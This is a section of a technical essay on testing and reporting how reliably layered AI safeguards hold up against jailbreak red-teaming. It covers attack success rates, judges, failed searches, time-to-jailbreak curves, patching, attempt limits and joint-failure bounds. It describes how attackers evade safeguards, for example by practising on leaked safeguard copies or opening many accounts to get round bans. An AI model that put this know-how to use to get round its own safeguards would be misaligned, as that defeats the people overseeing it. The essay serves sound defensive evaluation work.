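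## How should reliability under attack be tested and reported?

Ordinary traffic rarely gives a useful upper limit on how often safeguards miss attacks, so a developer who wants one has to have people or programs attack the safeguards. These tests usually produce an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge (a person or another model) counts as successful.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that testers must first define. The definition covers what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers pursue and in what proportions, what the attackers know, what resources they have, and how testers combine repeated tries. Chouldechova and colleagues find that jailbreak studies commonly compare rates with mismatched definitions, which is like comparing three-year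 survival on one drug with two-year survival on another. For example, the chance of success on one try can differ by a factor of hundreds from the chance of at least one success in a thousand tries.

Attack success rates also depend on how harm is judged. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 red-teaming papers and compares eight ways of judging harm on identical model outputs. The choice of judge and cutoff changed the success rates and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. The experiments covered only two open models and one set of English prompts, so they don't show how often this choice reverses model rankings.

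The same prompt may not produce the same answer twice. Alotaibi and Ahmed re-sent 700 prompts with settings meant to remove randomness, and 6.3% of the responses changed. They also treat the same seven safeguards in a different order as a different system. A red-team result therefore estimates how often one team, with one method and budget, gets past one version of a safeguard stack, as scored by one judge.

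### When a search finds nothing

Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack on Llama 2 let through none of 300 attempts. They report this as no successful attack found within the stated search budget, not as a success rate of zero. If the attempts had been independent, the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit of 1% on the attack success rate, but that limit would apply only to more runs of the same search on similar requests.

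A failed search can also make a safeguard look strong. On Llama 2, one run of the main search ended with 100 prompts aimed at the middle-layer probe, and the probe blocked 48 of them. It caught none of the other 52, which were wordings the search had found to evade it. The 48 it blocked were requests for which the search had run out of budget, and the search had succeeded on only one of these even with no safeguard in place. The 48% block rate therefore reflects the search's weakness, and reporting it as the share of attacks the probe stops would overstate the probe's reliability.

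How much we can learn from a failed attack depends on how likely it was to succeed against a weak system. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign that beats weak systems 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time. If it fails, the odds that the system is strong rise by a factor of nine. If weak systems give harmful answers to 1 prompt in 1,000 and strong ones to 1 in 2,000, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 results with no harmful answers to provide as much evidence. A campaign's failure provides no evidence if it beats weak and strong systems equally often, or is too feeble to beat either.

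Testers can check for this by attacking a stack with a known hole, such as an older version that somebody has already broken. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), a research plan from another field, requires such a check. Under the plan, a search for attacks is inadequate if it can't rediscover known ones, whatever else it finds. The plan also calls for giving every system the same search budget, trying the attacks found against one system on all the others, and reporting the results only as lower bounds on what attackers can do.

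Testing with a weak attacker also makes a second safeguard look more valuable than it is. In the running example, the second safeguard cuts misses by a factor of about 6 against an attacker who sends ordinary demands, but by a factor of only 1.9 against one who has filtered inputs through one practice safeguard. A developer who tested only with the weaker attacker would conclude that the two safeguards complement each other well.

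### Attack the whole stack and record every layer

An estimate that combines results from separate searches can be too high or too low, and a developer who attacks the assembled stack doesn't need one. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) likewise argues that red teams should prioritize the safety of whole systems over the robustness of models.

When a whole stack is tested at once and is strong, few attacks succeed, so testers have little to learn from, and a blocked attack doesn't reveal which layers would have stopped it. Testing everything at once is also often impractical, according to *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a May 2025 post by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. Account bans, for example, leave testers less time to look for weaknesses because they keep losing their accounts, as *An Example Safety Case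 for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) points out. The paper proposes testing all the other safeguards together, telling testers when they would have been banned, and adding the time they would have needed to overcome the ban.

A developer can learn more from each attack by recording every layer's decision. If a veto stack stops at the first block, nobody learns whether the later layers would have caught the attack. In *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (2013), where pfd means probability of failure on demand, Littlewood and Povyakalo wanted engineers to record when one channel is outvoted, even if the whole system works. They knew of no system where engineers did this routinely. Running the later layers after a block takes extra computing, but it lets the developer measure joint miss rates for every pair of layers and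 identify attacks that only one layer stopped. This works for layers that judge text, but not for those that change what the model sees, such as a priming prompt.

### Report types of attack and the effort they took

An overall success rate can hide large differences between types of request. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a model that took experts much longer to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harmful requests. Even within one category of misuse, some models answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak.

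Reporting by type takes more tests, since showing that the failure rate is below 1% requires about 300 independent tests without a failure for each type. Detailed results could also show attackers which type the safeguards handle worst. A developer can give the full breakdown to outside reviewers and publish a redacted version, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* suggests for the overall justification of a set of safeguards.

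The institute also measures how long an attack takes to develop. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across a range of biological misuse requests for one model, and more than 7 hours for another model released six months later. This is good evidence of progress, but the 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the longer one required a new method. If someone published the new method, the next attacker might also need only minutes, so a report should state whether an attack was already public.

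*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) treats red teaming as a wait for the first success within a fixed budget and analyzes it with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Suppose ten testers each have 40 hours, and four succeed after 5, 12, 20 and 33 hours. Those four took 17.5 hours on average, but that figure ignores the other six. Counting the six as if they had succeeded at 40 hours raises the average to 31 hours, which is still too low because none of them had succeeded by then. It's better to publish a curve showing the share of testers who had succeeded by each hour. Here it would show 10% by hour 5 and 40% by hour 33, with a median above 40 hours.

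For automated attacks, Feng and colleagues propose reporting the number of tries needed to succeed on a chosen share of harmful requests, such as 90%. This number may differ greatly between two attacks that do equally well on the first try. It is predicted from a smaller test, so a report should also state how many tries the testers made.

Later successes can be more informative than the first. Clymer and colleagues propose plotting the number of harmful requests each tester gets answered against the time spent. If the first answer takes seven hours and the next fifty take a few minutes each, the tester has found a general method. A stack that takes attackers an hour per request might be much safer, even though its first failure comes sooner.

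### Use several attackers, and turn the safeguards off

Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model looked much stronger against one kind of search than against the other. The UK AI Security Institute warned in November 2026 that the choice of attack policy can make evaluations of monitors misleading. Developers should therefore use attackers who work in different ways and report the attackers' best result as well as their average.

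Attack methods are hard to compare fairly because a "try" means something different in each. Alotaibi and Ahmed reason that a smaller budget may explain why a search does worse than one with more tries, but can't explain why it does better. Adding more attackers raises the lower bound on what an attacker can achieve but never produces an upper bound.

Testers should also run every attack with the safeguards turned off. Otherwise they can't tell whether an attack failed because of the safeguards, the model's own refusals or a poor search. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend this whenever testers try the same prompts on several safeguards, because it showed which layers made no difference.

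A single comparison run isn't enough. Two runs on unprotected Llama 2 had a correlation of 0.504, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. A third run lowered the average correlation to 0.304, which eight pairs exceeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed also suggest two quick checks before a full experiment: attacking the unprotected model and sending it harmless requests. If no attack succeeds, or the model already refuses nearly everything, the experiment won't reveal much about the safeguards.

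For a model with dangerous abilities, this comparison requires giving testers an unprotected version under tight security, but it lets the developer score partial successes. Clymer and colleagues would score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model gives.

### After a repair

When a red team finds a weakness, the developer usually fixes it and tries the same attack again. Suppose the hard class contains a million wordings, and two safeguards both miss the same 360,000. A red team reports 180 of these, and the developer blocks exactly those, which changes θ only on the reported inputs. None of the 180 gets through on the retest, but the pair still misses the other 359,820, so a fresh search of the hard class would succeed almost as often as before.

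Retraining can do better, because a classifier may learn from 180 examples to catch similar ones. The developer can check whether it has by keeping half of the reported attacks out of training and testing the classifier on them afterwards. Only a new search can show whether a different kind of attack still works.

Clymer and colleagues let the developer train on red-team attacks only through the same patching process that will run after release. This prevents the safeguards from becoming unusually good at stopping the kinds of attacks these testers tend to use. Training both safeguards on the same reported attacks may also make their remaining weak points more alike, for the same reason that giving separate software teams the same correction makes their programs' failures more alike.

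A fresh search can take as much work as the original. Returning testers already know the system, so the developer should count their earlier hours as part of the effort. New testers lack that knowledge, but they may try something the first team never considered.

### A safeguard that might be perfect

Some claims depend much less on which inputs arrive. One is the claim that a channel has no flaws, which Littlewood and John Rushby studied in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012). The second channel in such a system is simple enough that engineers might prove it correct. The proof or its assumptions may contain a mistake, so they can't be certain, but they can estimate the probability that the channel has any flaw.

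Let p be the probability that safeguard A misses a random demand, and let r be the probability that safeguard B is imperfect, meaning that it misses at least one demand in a defined class. Both can miss a demand in that class only if A misses it and B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect doesn't depend on which demand arrives, so

P(both miss) ≤ p × r

If A misses 1 demand in 400 and there is a 5% chance that B has a flaw, the probability that both miss a given demand is at most 1 in 8,000. The two figures can be multiplied because r, here 5%, is the probability that B can miss anything at all, not the rate at which it misses demands.

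This product may no longer be a valid limit if an attacker finds B's flaw and sends only inputs that exploit it, because A may miss those inputs much more often than 1 time in 400. If A's chance of missing any given input is at most 0.6, as in the running example, the limit rises to 3%. If the attacker has also studied the deployed copy of A, the limit is r, or 5%.

That 5% limit holds for any mix of inputs in the class and any number of tries, so a possibly perfect safeguard has a 95% chance of never being beaten. By contrast, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually beat a pair of safeguards with even a small joint miss rate.

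Nobody has a mathematical definition of a harmful biology question, so nobody can prove that a classifier catches them all. Proof is more realistic for safeguards on an AI agent's actions. If a database itself rejects an agent's deletion commands, engineers might be able to prove that the agent can't delete it. A rule that searches the agent's text for deletion commands is weaker, because the agent could disguise the command.

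Even a correct proof covers only what the safeguard can check. Engineers could prove that a payment program pays only accounts listed in the vendor record, but an attacker who forged that record, as in Zanolini's experiment, would still get paid. Simple rules may also block legitimate actions.

### Limits on attempts

A developer can also limit how many tries each user gets, but how well this works depends on how hard it is to open new accounts. In the running example, someone who gets five ordinary tries at a pair with the average joint miss rate has a 0.2% chance of success. Someone with a thousand accounts gets 5,000 tries and has an 87% chance.

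Limits on tries do even less against attackers who practice elsewhere, because these attackers need few tries that the defender can see. An attacker whose first try works may never trigger a ban, because bans usually follow blocked requests.

Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, describe an extreme case. They measured an attacker's effort by the number of encryption keys tried against a control system with three redundant channels. The attacker might need to intercept only one message and could then test keys privately for years, so limiting visible attempts would not help. Attackers of AI systems could also test privately if they had a leaked copy of a safeguard, or a similar one that anyone can download.

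Limits on attempts therefore need their own test. Clymer and colleagues propose having a separate red team try to get around the identity checks that stop banned users from returning. Experts would then adjust the result for illegal methods that testers can't use. Adding the time needed to get around these checks to the time needed to find a jailbreak assumes that the two tasks are separate, which may be wrong if someone sells a jailbreak together with a supply of accounts.

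### Believing that a pair is "not worse than independence"

Littlewood and Povyakalo's bound grew out of conversations with engineers who were licensing a two-channel protection system. The system was required to have no more than 1 failure per million demands. The engineers claimed failure rates of 1 in 10,000 for one channel and 1 in 100 for the other, and multiplied them to reach that target. They thought both figures were pessimistic enough to make up for modest dependence between the channels.

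Littlewood and Povyakalo wanted to make that reasoning explicit. They ask an assessor for a probability that the channels' failures are "not worse than independence", meaning that the channels fail together no more often than multiplication predicts. The remaining probability, d, is the assessor's doubt. If the belief is true, the joint failure rate is at most the product of the two rates. If it is false, the joint rate can still be no higher than that of the better channel. So

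P(both miss) ≤ (1 − d) × p₁p₂ + d × min(p₁, p₂)

If two channels each fail on 1 demand in 1,000, a doubt of 10% puts the limit on joint failure at about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the product of their failure rates, and most of it comes from the doubt. If the pair then handles 2,000 representative demands without a joint failure, the limit falls to about 1 in 50,000 and the doubt to 3.7%.

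A claim of 1 joint failure in a million demands is much harder to support. Suppose one channel fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and the other on 1 in 1,000. An assessor with 10% doubt needs 43,667 demands without a joint failure, while one with 1% doubt needs only 1,055.

It is hard to know how much doubt is reasonable. Littlewood and Povyakalo cite an analysis of Knight and Leveson's programs in which a statistical test rejected "not worse than independence" for 23 of 162 pairs, suggesting a doubt of 14%. That figure is probably too low, because a test can fail to detect dependence between programs that rarely fail. The condition is also all or nothing, so a pair that fails together even 1% more often than independence predicts violates it, and the formula then allows for complete overlap.

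An assessor could avoid this by stating a looser belief. Suppose two safeguards each miss 1% of attacks, and the assessor is 95% sure that the rate at which both miss is at most three times the product of their individual miss rates. The limit is then 1 in 1,300. If the assessor is only 50% sure that the joint rate is no higher than the product, the limit is 1 in 200.

Under attack, the belief and both miss rates have to refer to the attack profile. On hard inputs alone, the average pair in the running example fails together exactly as often as multiplication predicts, so the belief is true. Each safeguard still misses 60% of those inputs, and with 10% doubt the limit on joint failure is 38%. On inputs that have already got past one earlier safeguard, the belief is false, because joint failure is 3.3 times the product. For the pair with complementary weak points, the belief is true on ordinary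 demands and false on an even mix of types 3 and 4. An assessor can therefore reasonably hold this belief about a pair only for a stated profile.

This restriction still applies after clean tests, because the update formula only works if the test demands represent the demand profile in the claim. An attacker changes that profile by learning from each blocked request or by repeating the first attack that succeeds.

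Littlewood and Povyakalo think their formula may be most useful for challenging other people's claims. Suppose a developer reports that two safeguards each miss 1 in 100 attacks of a certain kind, and claims that both together miss fewer than 1 in 5,000. Without tests of the pair, accepting that claim requires being at least about 99% sure that the safeguards fail together no more often than multiplying their miss rates predicts. In Yang's tests, every pair of language-model judges failed together more often than multiplication predicts, so few assessors could justify that much confidence in similar safeguards under attack.

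### Current practice

Published guidance on AI safeguards already recommends some of these practices. In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute advised developers to state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, list the safeguards, collect evidence, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether all this is enough. The institute also encourages developers to involve outside testers. But it accepts red-team results for either the combined safeguards or individual ones, so a developer could test safeguards individually and assume that the combination works.

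*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, proposes using a safety case to justify releasing a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer can base this argument on the model's inability to provide dangerous help, but once a model can provide such help, the developer has to show that the safeguards work.

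Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote an example of such an argument for a hypothetical developer. They convert the red team's results into delay rather than multiplying the miss rates of layers. Suppose a novice needs answers to 60 requests and makes 3 a day, which takes 20 days with an unprotected model. If getting past the safeguards takes another 15 days in total, the novice reaches the same chance of success after 35 days. The developer then estimates how many people would persist that long and how much harm they would cause.

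Coincident failures affect this calculation only through the time it takes to find them, so the developer doesn't need to assume that safeguards fail independently. But the result depends on testers being more capable than the attackers, whom Clymer and colleagues define as novices with less than $30,000. It also depends on expert guesses about how persistent attackers are. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

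They expect safeguards to weaken after release, when many more people look for jailbreaks, so their developer keeps testing and fixes any dangerous weakness within a month. In their example simulation, risk took three months to cross the threshold after a general jailbreak appeared. They acknowledge that the argument is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests or develop quickly.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests rely less on calculation. Its trends report gives hours of expert effort and describes attacks on deployed systems with several layers. In every system it had tested, the institute found a jailbreak that worked across many harmful requests. In February 2026, it announced an automated method for producing such jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its end-to-end tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. These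 results are a strong reason to ask how long a stack holds and how quickly its developer can repair it, rather than whether anyone can break it.

Common standards are still at an early stage. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported that an international network of government institutes had completed its first best-practice guidance, which covers AI evaluation in general. In October 2026, the UK institute said it would work with industry on technical practices for developers of advanced AI.

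### A model claim

A developer might word a claim about a stack as follows. The numbers are invented.

> **Claim.** A person with no more skill, money or information than the testers has at most a 20% chance of getting detailed answers to three or more of the listed biology requests from version 4.2 of the stack within 40 hours of work. **Evidence.** Thirty outside testers, using two kinds of attack, each spent up to 40 hours on the assembled stack. Two succeeded, after 19 and 31 hours. If the testers' results are independent, the upper limit on the success rate is 20% with 95% confidence. With the safeguards off, all thirty succeeded within an hour. The annex gives results by type of request and the share of harmless requests that the stack refused. No figure comes from multiplying the miss rates of separate layers. **Limits.** The claim does not cover attackers who share methods, practice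 on a copy of a safeguard, or use languages and formats outside the test. It lapses after 90 days, or sooner if the developer changes the model or any safeguard, or if someone publishes a method that works. The developer will renew it only after a new search for successful attacks.
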